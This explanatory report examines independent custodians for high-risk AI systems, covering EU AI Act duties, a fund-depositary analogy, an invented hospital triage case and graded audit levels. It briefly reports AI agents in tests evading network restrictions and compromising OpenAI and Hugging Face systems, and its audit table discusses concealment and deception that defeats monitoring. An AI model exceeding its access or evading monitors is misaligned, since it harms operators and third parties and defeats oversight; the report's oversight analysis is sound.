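# Independent custodians for high-risk AI systems: duties, independence, liability and capture

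## What is a custodian of an AI system?

A custodian of an AI system is, in the broadest sense, a person or organisation with lasting responsibility for looking after it. An AI system here means software that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The phrase "AI custodian" has no settled meaning. No law yet creates an office under that name, and writers use it for at least three different parties: an employee who keeps a company's AI systems within the rules, the party that must pay when a system does harm, and an outsider who watches a system on behalf of the public.

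### Three uses of the word

The Polish data protection lawyer Piotr Foitzik proposes the in-house version in *The case for appointing an 'AI custodian' for AI governance*, an opinion article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Foitzik's custodian is a member of staff responsible for a system's compliance from its creation to its retirement. One person may look after many systems and need not be a technical expert. The custodian handles low and medium risks day to day and refers high risks to more senior people. Foitzik models the role on privacy programmes in which ordinary staff are responsible for a particular use of personal data and ask the privacy team for help. The same job exists under other names. For example, Australian government guidance, *9. Accountability*, asks agencies to identify the person who oversees an AI system's continuing performance and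 safety.

Lawyers in countries with a French-style civil code have long used "custodian" in a different sense, to mean the party that uses, directs and controls a thing and must compensate people whom it injures. Abdou (2025), in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*, proposes extending this rule, as it stood in the civil code of the United Arab Emirates, to those who operate AI systems. A custodian in this sense need not be independent of anyone.

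The public-interest version of a custodian has the least settled terminology. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write of a "supervisor" with authority to stop a system, and ask of any outside checker whether the company pays it, what it can see, and what happens when it disagrees. Dignum (2025), in *From Responsible AI to Custodianship of AI*, uses "custodianship" to mean continuing care and accountability to the communities that a technology affects. Dignum prefers the term to "responsible AI", which Dignum thinks has shrunk to checklists and branding. But Dignum's custodianship is a set of commitments for everyone who designs, deploys or governs AI, not a post to which someone could be appointed.

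Suppose a hospital buys software that decides the order in which its emergency department sees patients. Foitzik's custodian would be a hospital employee, perhaps in the compliance office. The civil-law custodian would most likely be the hospital itself, since it uses and controls the software. The public's overseer would work for neither the hospital nor the software company, and would owe a duty to the patients.

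Our working definition is closest to the last of these. A custodian is a named person or body with continuing responsibility for watching a particular AI system on behalf of people other than its owner, with access to the system and some power to act. No statute contains this definition, and none of the writers above proposes it. "Continuing" excludes a single inspection, however thorough. The custodian must be named so that, after an accident, people can establish who was supposed to be watching. For a company's own decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues are stricter about naming and want an individual rather than a committee or a job title.

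### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system may need a custodian if its failure could seriously harm people, which rules out systems such as spam filters. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation published in 2024, offers an existing way to draw this boundary. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026.

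The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale. The second is if its use appears on a list of sensitive uses in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions software that sorts CVs for recruiters and software that scores the creditworthiness of loan applicants. Emergency patient triage, the hospital's use, is also on the list.

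Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on how far it influences a decision. In the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a program that ranks emergency calls by urgency is high-risk, while one that only transcribes calls on a bad line is not. The page also classes as high-risk emergency-department software that prioritises patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. These examples come from guidance that was still open to comment in May 2026 (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026), so the boundaries may change. A company may also exempt a system on the high-risk list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The company must document that judgement, but Article 6 does not require anyone else to approve it first.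 The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The start was delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

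The Act deals separately with general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It associates the most advanced of these with "systemic risk", meaning a danger that arises from the model's unusual capabilities, could affect public health, security or society as a whole, and can spread through everything built on the model. The Act does not call these advanced models "high-risk", because it reserves that term for systems in particular uses. From here on, this report uses "high-risk" for both those systems and the most advanced models, because the failure of a very capable model could also hurt a great many people, and much of the recent argument about outside overseers concerns such models.

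Under the Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that wrote its own triage software would be both.

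The roles can also shift after a sale. If the hospital substantially modifies the software, it can legally become the provider. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal rules for halting AI systems, points out that the original company then stops being the provider of that specific system but must still cooperate with the new provider. A custodian would have to track these changes, because the party that sees the patients often cannot repair a fault.

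Article 14 of the Act, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes, already requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people a deployer assigns to oversee them can spot malfunctions, disregard an output and stop the system safely. In the emergency department, that person might be the senior nurse on shift. But the nurse works for the hospital and has other duties, so Article 14 does not by itself create a custodian.

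### Five features of any oversight arrangement

Job titles reveal little about what an overseer can accomplish. Five features are more informative.

- **What it covers:** one system, every system in an organisation, or only certain decisions, and for how long.
- **What the overseer can see:** published documents, selected records, or the running system and the staff who work on it.
- **What the overseer can do:** write an opinion, demand an answer, delay a release, or switch the system off.
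- **Whom the overseer reports to:** a manager, the board, a regulator or the public.
- **Who appoints and pays:** usually whoever can also decline to renew the appointment.

The table applies these features to four arrangements. The annual auditor is modeled in practice by New York City's requirement, in force since 2023, for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access like that of its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, promised in September 2026 to admit them. A board safety committee is a group of directors whose responsibilities include the safety of the company's AI.

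| Arrangement | What it covers | What the overseer can see | What the overseer can do | Whom the overseer reports to | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foitzik's in-house custodian | Assigned systems, from creation to retirement | Internal records and colleagues' knowledge | Decide on low and medium risks; escalate high ones | More senior people in the organisation | The employer |
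| Annual auditor | A system or process, against stated criteria, over a set period | Evidence relevant to those criteria | Give an opinion | The client, and sometimes a regulator or the public | Usually the company under audit |
| Embedded evaluator | A developer's most capable models | Roughly what employees see | Test, question and warn | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Board safety committee | Safety decisions across the company | What managers supply or the committee requests | Depends on its mandate, from advice to a veto | The full board | The board appoints; the company pays |

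None of the four clearly meets the working definition. Foitzik's custodian comes close on continuity, access and power, but acts for the employer. The auditor leaves when the opinion is finished, and can also be less independent than it appears. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) observes that New York's definition of an independent auditor covers only who the auditor is, not whether the audit relies on the same underlying AI model as the system under examination or whether the company could have rewritten the logs.

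Embedded evaluators see more than any other outsider, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, independent evaluators today can only observe and warn, not stop anything. Whether a warning counts as "some power to act" depends on what follows from it. A right to take the matter to a regulator would count, unlike a right to send the company a memo.

A board committee may have real authority, but its members owe their duties to the company, and they oversee a whole business instead of one system. Such committees are also uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety policies on whether they had a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver got more than 25%, and both got 90%.

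### The case for the office, and the case against it

The main argument for a custodian is that those who supply and use an AI system gain from it, while others bear most of the harm when it goes wrong. If the triage software lets the emergency department treat more patients with fewer staff, the hospital saves money and the provider earns its fee. If the software places some patients too low in the queue, those patients bear most of the harm. The hospital does not want this, but it has less reason to look for the problem than the patients would if they were able to check.

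The sums are far larger among developers of the most capable models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors with such commitments will not let the companies slow down.

Regulators are supposed to correct for this, but a national authority with thousands of systems to supervise will rarely examine any one of them, and will often rely on information from the owner when it does. In the AI laws it surveyed, *The Law of Stop* found only two risk triggers that do not depend on the regulated company. One, in Korea, concerns imminent harm to life or body. The other, a transitional power in Vietnam, rests on the state's own finding of serious harm. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the regulation,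 similarly objects that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or redress.

Funding also limits regulators. *The policy organisation interface* describes how Poland's digital ministry planned a fully independent AI authority, then scaled the plan back after the finance ministry objected on fiscal grounds. The authority will now rely on the digital ministry for operational support.

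Owners can miss things too, even with complete access. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in training and security tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider might not have understood it any sooner, but someone with no product to finish and the specific job of following up odd signals would have had a better reason to keep investigating.

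The opposing view is that existing regulators and ordinary liability are enough. As a post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blogs (2026) explains, a lender or employer that uses AI in its decisions must still obey existing discrimination rules. A hospital that expects to pay for injuries also has a financial reason to monitor its own software, and it may know the software's weaknesses better than an outsider would.

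*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time. On that view, a custodian adds another expense to rules that are already too heavy.

The European Commission says existing legislation gives some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm. When a surgical robot cuts an artery, the patient and the surgeon know that something went wrong, and a court has an event to examine. But if triage software makes patients with unusual heart attack symptoms wait twenty minutes longer on average, no single patient could detect the delay. Someone would have to compare the records of thousands of visits, and a lawsuit is unlikely to begin before then.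 A regulator could demand those records and compare them itself. It is not yet known whether European regulators will do this routinely, since the Act's duties for triage software do not begin until December 2027.

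## What would a custodian have to do?

A custodian would have to do more than compare thousands of patient records. To interpret the comparison, it would need to know which version of the software ranked each patient and have reason to trust the records. It would also need to agree with the hospital beforehand on what happens if the results are bad. Its work therefore starts before the hospital turns the software on, and some of it continues after the hospital turns the software off for good.

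### From registration to retirement

Foitzik lists duties for an in-house custodian, most of which would also suit an outside one. The first is to record each system's source, use and basic technical details in an inventory. An outside custodian should also record the version number and the names of the people who oversee the system. Without the version number, nobody can establish months later whether the same software was used for two patients with the same symptoms.

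Before the system goes into use, Foitzik's custodian leads an assessment of its effects on safety, privacy, human rights and discrimination, among other things. Because specialists in security and compliance also contribute, Foitzik argues that one person should be responsible for getting the assessment finished. A custodian from outside should probably check the owner's assessment instead of leading it, because a custodian who had led it would later have to find fault with their own work.

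The custodian then keeps the records up to date and decides whether to approve changes to the system. Foitzik does not treat approving updates as a separate duty, but it matters a great deal for AI because an update can change how a product behaves without changing its name. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. The custodian and the owner should agree beforehand which changes need approval. Retraining the model would need it, but a new screen layout might not.

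While the system runs, Foitzik's custodian checks whether it achieves its purpose, tracks its risks and benefits, asks for more resources when necessary, and tells the people concerned about incidents and errors. High-risk decisions go to someone more senior, with help from the organisation's AI compliance team, and the most serious questions go to an ethics committee.

That rule makes sense for an employee, since few hospitals would let a compliance officer close a service alone, but it suits an outside custodian less well. If every serious decision returns to the owner's managers, the custodian loses influence where the owner and the public are most likely to disagree. The custodian needs a line of escalation that ends at a regulator. Foitzik's list includes no power to stop anything, but some dangers develop faster than any escalation, so the custodian also needs a limited power to halt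 the system in the meantime.

Foitzik notes that some duties outlast the system, such as dealing with people's rights to redress. When the system is retired, someone has to make sure the records survive, no forgotten copy keeps running, and any replacement is ready.

### What a custodian holds and what it watches

These duties combine safekeeping and monitoring. A custodian may hold logs, old versions of the software, copies of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its outputs), or the keys needed to release or stop the model. Holding these mostly takes good security. A custodian also monitors the system's results, the provider's changes, and the staff who use the system, which takes expertise and time.

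The owner usually keeps the logs and so controls the evidence after an accident. A custodian can reduce this problem without holding patients' data. A standard calculation turns each day's log file into a short code, which changes if anyone edits the file. A custodian who stores these codes can later prove that a log is unaltered, although not that the system recorded everything it should have.

For software itself, the usual arrangement is escrow. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells the service, describes an agreement among a developer, a client and an independent agent. The agent stores the source code and releases it to the client only after a specified event, such as the developer's insolvency. ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?* says the deposit for an AI system may also include model files, settings, technical documentation and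 instructions for running it, and recommends updating the deposit as the system changes. An agent holding an outdated model could not reproduce the current system's decisions.

Ordinary escrow protects the client. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, another vendor's guide, lists release events that include bankruptcy, breach of contract and a provider's decision to withdraw or replace a model, but not harm to third parties. The agent notifies the developer and allows time for a dispute before releasing anything, which would be too slow if patients were in danger. A custodian's agreement would need to provide for release when there is a serious incident or a regulator requests it, with any dispute settled afterwards.

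Each additional copy of the most capable models' weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. One alternative is to let outsiders test a model without handing it over. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined put a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the institute into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents neither side could read. Each side could approve or refuse the computations, and the test took under two hours. As the paper acknowledges, both the model, GPT-2, and the questions were already public, so the trial showed that the procedure works but not that it would protect a real secret. The trial also gave the institute no way to stop the model.

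A custodian would have that kind of control if it held the key needed to run a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model, but nobody could run it outside authorised environments until an oversight body supplied the key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Model locking would require specially designed chips, and it would not address dangers that arise during training.

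If the owner needs the custodian's key only once, the custodian controls the system's release but has no control over it afterward. To stop a system later, the custodian would have to issue keys that expire. But then a custodian who forgot to renew a key could shut down a hospital's triage software. Expiring keys seem better suited to a new general-purpose model that nobody depends on yet.

Someone has to monitor the software to discover that it ranks some patients too low, because even a perfect archive would not reveal this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this oversight into three layers. In real time, a clinician corrects a single output. At the systemic layer, someone studies many outputs and has the system retrained or the work reorganised. At the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a senior radiologist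 reviews diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time.

A custodian would monitor mainly at the systemic layer, where, as Gaube and colleagues note, unfairness to a group shows up. They also stress that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise a problem and the means to act on it, and warn that responsibility without those means creates only an illusion of control. Whether people can do this kind of monitoring well is a separate, difficult question.

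### The investment fund's depositary

The most developed legal model for combining safekeeping with oversight comes from finance. Under Article 22 of the UCITS Directive, the EU law on a common type of investment fund sold to the public, every fund must have a single depositary, typically a bank. The manager chooses the investments, and the depositary looks after them and checks on the manager.

The first of the depositary's three duties is safekeeping. It holds the fund's shares and bonds in separate accounts that identify them as the fund's. For assets that cannot be held this way, the depositary verifies that the fund owns them and keeps a record. It may not use the assets for its own benefit, and if it goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take them.

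The depositary also monitors cash, making sure that investors' payments arrive and that all the fund's money sits in properly named accounts. Finally, it oversees the manager, checking that they value the fund correctly, issue and redeem investors' units lawfully, and apply the income as the fund's rules require. It must carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with the law or the fund's rules.

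This limited veto would suit a custodian of AI. A depositary does not refuse a purchase just because it thinks the shares are a bad buy, and a custodian could likewise refuse only the updates that fail criteria agreed in advance with the hospital. Refusals would then be easier to defend, and the custodian would not drift into redesigning the product. But the criteria will miss faults that nobody foresaw, so the custodian also needs some way to act on them.

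A custodian's contract could also follow the depositary's. The rules on EUR-Lex (2020), the EU's database of law, require that contract to describe the depositary's services, its procedures for each type of asset, and how it will safeguard assets and oversee the fund. Better Regulation's *Article 9 Cash monitoring* requires the manager to give the depositary, from the first day and continuously, everything it needs for a clear overview of the fund's cash. The depositary can therefore check the cash without first suspecting a problem. For a triage system, the equivalent would be a continuous feed of information about results and updates.

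The comparison has limits. When a depositary holds a fund's shares, the manager cannot easily sell them without its knowledge. A provider can copy a model's weights, though, so a custodian who holds one copy has evidence and a backup but no control over the other copies. Cash is also easier to check than judgement, because an account's balance is either right or wrong, whereas two experienced nurses may disagree about how urgent a patient was. A depositary, which must usually replace securities lost in its custody, can therefore tell when it has failed more easily than a custodian of an AI system could.

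### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act covers many of these duties but divides them between the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out five things that a provider's design must enable human overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
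- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In an emergency department, the software's safe state would have to leave nurses a list of waiting patients to work from, perhaps in order of arrival, rather than a blank screen.

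Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires someone who can override the system, not just someone who is present. A regulator can easily see whether a hospital has assigned and trained that person, but not whether they could recognise a bad ranking and reverse it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duties as deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the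 logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell patients that the system helps make decisions about them.

Article 26 does not require the overseers to be independent of the deployer, and it preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own staff and resources. An employee with enough training and authority could serve as the overseer even while reporting to the manager who bought the software. The article also does not require anyone outside the hospital to hold a copy of the logs.

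Both articles start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the postponed dates that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* also gives. Triage software can fall into either category. If it only sets the order of patients, the earlier date applies. If it also assesses or diagnoses them, it may be a medical device. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the lawyer Nils Lölfing, who explains that the Act treats an AI device as high-risk when a notified body (an independent assessor) has to approve it. In practice, that covers roughly the EU's second-lowest class of medical device and everything above it, and the later date applies to these devices.

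Under the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), a system that enters service before the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A hospital's duties could therefore depend on what changed in a particular update, which is another reason for someone to keep a reliable version history.

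The same amendment lets deployers use sensitive personal data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but does not require them to. It also forbids them from passing the data to other parties. Read strictly, this would prevent a hospital from giving an outside custodian the patient records needed to check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group. The hospital would have to compare results across ethnic groups itself and give the custodian only the totals.

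### A year with the triage software

In this invented example, a hospital begins using triage software in January 2028. Its emergency department sees 5,000 patients a month, 400 of whom speak to staff through an interpreter. The software sets the order in which patients are seen but does not diagnose them, so Articles 14 and 26 already apply. An outside custodian, under contract with the hospital and the provider, receives regular information and an archive of every version, and can impose a short pause.

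In January the custodian registers the version, checks the hospital's assessment and stores a copy of the software. It also agrees with the hospital on how to measure mistakes. Each month it will pick 600 visits at random, half of them by patients with interpreters. Senior nurses who were not on duty will rank those patients again without seeing the software's answer, and the custodian will receive the totals. At three minutes a record, this takes the nurses 30 hours a month. In March they find that the software ranked too low 24 of the 300 patients with interpreters (8%) and 24 of the 300 without.

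The provider sends an update in April and describes it as a speed improvement. At the custodian's request, the hospital runs it on 1,000 stored cases. The overall results match the old version's, so the custodian approves the update, and the hospital installs it on 16 April. Only 30 of the stored cases involved an interpreter. The old version ranked two of those too low and the new one ranked four too low, but nobody notices the difference.

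April's review finds that the software ranked 33 of the 300 patients with interpreters too low, against 24 of the others. Even if the software treated the two groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one month in ten. The custodian asks the provider what else changed and warns the nurses on shift to double-check low rankings for patients with interpreters, but it does not order a pause.

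In May, the first full month with the update, the figures are 45 and 24. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 months, and the April figures had already raised suspicion about the same group. On 5 June the custodian orders the hospital to return to the archived version, and notifies the medical director and the provider. The hospital tells the market surveillance authority. The provider soon finds the cause: the new version rates cases as more urgent when the nurses' notes are longer, and notes tend to be shorter when the conversation goes through an interpreter.

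About 650 patients with interpreters came in while the update was running, and it probably ranked about 45 of them too low whom the previous version would have ranked correctly. The hospital traces these patients and finds that one, who had sepsis, waited three hours and suffered lasting harm. The hospital must report this immediately as a serious incident. The custodian adds 300 interpreter cases to the stored tests, and in August it approves a corrected version that passes them.

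In November another patient complains about a visit on 20 April. The hospital still has the record because in June the custodian told it to keep everything from the affected weeks. The law requires it to keep logs for only six months, so without that instruction it could have deleted the record in October. The custodian's public report in December describes the fault and the custodian's failure to catch it in testing. By then the provider has announced that it will stop supporting the product in 2029, so the custodian also starts a list of the records and versions that must outlast the product.

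### Who may order a pause, and what a wrong one would cost

In this example, several people could have intervened. The nurse on shift may disregard any ranking and could press the stop button in an emergency. The medical director may suspend the software, and must do so if the hospital has reason to think the software presents a risk of the kind described in the Act. The market surveillance authority can require the hospital or the provider to act. The custodian has only the powers its contract provides, and none under the Act. A sensible contract might let the custodian order a pause of up to 72 hours, after which the medical director must either extend the pause or explain to the authority why not.

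In June the custodian had to choose what kind of pause to order. Suppose nurses working without the software would rank 10% of all patients too low, slightly more than the old version's 8%. The monthly results would be as follows, again with invented figures.

| Choice | Patients with interpreters ranked too low (of 400) | Other patients ranked too low (of 4,600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the update | 60 | 368 | 428 |
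| Stop the software, with nurses ranking everyone | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Have nurses rank only patients with interpreters | 40 | 368 | 408 |
| Return to the archived version | 32 | 368 | 400 |

Each month, stopping the software would help 20 patients with interpreters and harm 92 others. Going back to the old version is better for everyone, but it is possible only because the custodian kept a working copy. If the update had also fixed a security flaw, the old version might be unsafe, and the best choice would be to have nurses rank the affected group.

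The custodian may not legally have this choice. Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend use of "that system" but does not specify whether running an earlier version of the same product counts as suspension. If it does not, the hospital might have to choose the option with the most mistakes.

These results depend on the assumption that nurses alone do slightly worse than the software, for which there is some evidence. *Machine learning to predict hospital admission at triage in paediatric emergency care*, a meta-analysis, found that in an average of 84% of comparisons, machine-learning models gave a higher score to a child who later needed admission than to one who did not. It also notes that in several studies models distinguished between patients better than established triage scales did. But predicting admission is not the same as keeping patients safe, and a particular hospital's nurses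 may be better or worse than those in the studies.

The custodian found that the software disadvantages one group of patients, but ordinary triage can do the same. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* examined 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural health. Staff gave 8.5% of the children too low a priority and 57.1% too high a priority. The share given too low a priority was 10.4% among patients who preferred Spanish and 8.3% among those who preferred English. A hospital that stops using its software because it disadvantages one group may therefore return those patients to a process with the same fault.

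Ranking patients too high also does harm. It can crowd the department and waste scarce resources, according to *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*. A custodian who counted only patients ranked too low would encourage the provider to mark almost everyone as urgent, and truly urgent patients would then wait longer. The monthly review should count both kinds of mistake.

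A false alarm would also do harm. If the custodian had stopped the software in early May because of April's figures, and the gap had been due to chance, the nurses would have ranked about ten more patients too low over a three-day pause. False alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. A custodian who compared twenty groups every month, with samples of the same size, should expect a gap as large as May's about once a year from chance alone. Having nurses double-check the affected group for a few days while the hospital reviews a fresh sample would usually be safer than stopping the software at the first bad result.

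## How does a custodian differ from an auditor?

An auditor examines a past period and gives an opinion on it, while a custodian is responsible for what happens next. An auditor visiting the hospital in January 2029 would ask whether the hospital and the software provider had followed the agreed procedures during 2028, and could take weeks to answer. The custodian had to decide on 5 June 2028, from a few hundred reviewed cases, whether nurses should still be using the updated software the next morning.

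| | Auditor | Custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At intervals, usually after the period in question | Throughout the system's working life |
| Question | Did the organisation meet the stated criteria? | Is the system safe enough to keep running as it is? |
| Output | A signed opinion with reasons | Approvals, refusals, warnings and a continuous record |
| Power | To give a bad opinion or withhold a good one | To act within agreed limits, for example by ordering a 72-hour pause |
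| Responsibility | For the quality of the examination | For noticing faults and responding to them |

The difference in responsibility matters most after an accident. If a fault appears a week after a careful audit, the auditor has still done the job properly, because the opinion covered an earlier period. A custodian can't give that answer, and people will ask when the custodian should have noticed the fault and what they did about it, whether or not a court would make the auditor or the custodian pay.

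Auditors have some power, since a company can lose customers or insurance over a bad opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also recommends that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses them access without good reason, as financial auditors do. But someone else has to act on an auditor's opinion, whereas a custodian's order to pause takes effect at once. Embedded evaluators fall between the two roles, since they stay inside the company as a custodian would but so far can only report what they find.

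### Why one person should not do both jobs

The custodian approved the faulty April update after a test that included only 30 patients with interpreters. An auditor would want to know whether that test could have found the fault. The old version ranked 8% of patients with interpreters too low, and the update ranked 15% too low. Suppose the custodian had decided to reject any update that ranked six or more of the 30 patients too low. That rule would wrongly reject an update no worse than the old version about 3% of the time, which seems tolerable, but it would have caught the faulty update only about 29% of the time. With the 330 interpreter cases in the custodian's later, enlarged test set, a rule with the same rate of wrongful rejections would catch such an update more than 95% of the time.

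The auditor would therefore conclude that the April test was too small and that the custodian should have known this. A custodian auditing their own work would have to reach the same conclusion about themselves. Even an honest custodian would remember why the decision had seemed reasonable, and might check only for the problems they thought of the first time. Accountants call this a self-review threat.

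An auditor who tells a company exactly how to fix a problem faces the same conflict in reverse, because they will be judging their own advice when they return the following year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

Combining the jobs of custodian and auditor would save money, because the custodian already knows the system's history, while a new auditor has to learn it at the client's expense. A small hospital may not be able to afford two outsiders. A cheaper way to separate the jobs would be for the custodian to keep the evidence and a separate auditor to examine a sample of the custodian's decisions once a year. Investment funds already divide the work this way, with a depositary monitoring the fund from day to day and an independent auditor examining its annual accounts. The hospital's auditor should still choose some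 patient records directly, because an auditor who relied only on the custodian's files would miss the same problems the custodian missed.

### Four levels of assurance

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an advanced AI model. Two audits with the same title can therefore differ enormously in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose to show this difference by grading audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.

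The levels depend partly on access to the model. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and study the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. "White-box" access includes the weights and other inner workings.

| Level | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
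|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a little confidential information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
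| AAL-3, high | Several years, without a break | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring tools or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspection and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including hidden systems | Completely new methods of evasion; compromised chip suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

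At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and otherwise largely accept what the company tells them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of attack. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests. They also compare its release checklists and decision records with what staff say happened, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

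AAL-3 adds automated monitoring of the models and of the company's use of computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them, and several teams check its records independently. Brundage and colleagues think this level may eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

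In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already reach AAL-1 and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An AAL-3 auditor would closely resemble a custodian. The auditor would stay for years, see everything and review major decisions as the company made them, so the two roles would barely differ in timing. They would still differ in power, because the company would decide whether to train or release a model. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a certificate should lapse or be downgraded automatically when something important changes. If a law or a customer's contract required a valid certificate to run the system, the auditor could in effect switch the system off. The auditor would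 then share responsibility for the decisions under audit, and the self-review problem would return.

A less drastic solution is to divide the work by how fast things change. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. They suggest reviewing each release or serious incident when it happens and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. In the hospital, an auditor could examine staff training and the approval procedure every year, while the custodian reviews updates and monthly results.

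Auditors may also need to look more widely than a custodian does. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover a whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company only uses it internally. A custodian assigned to one product might never learn that such a model existed.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later. A company that hired its first auditor late in 2028 might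 not publish a report until 2029.

The law covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would almost certainly not cover the maker of the hospital's triage software. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning that a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

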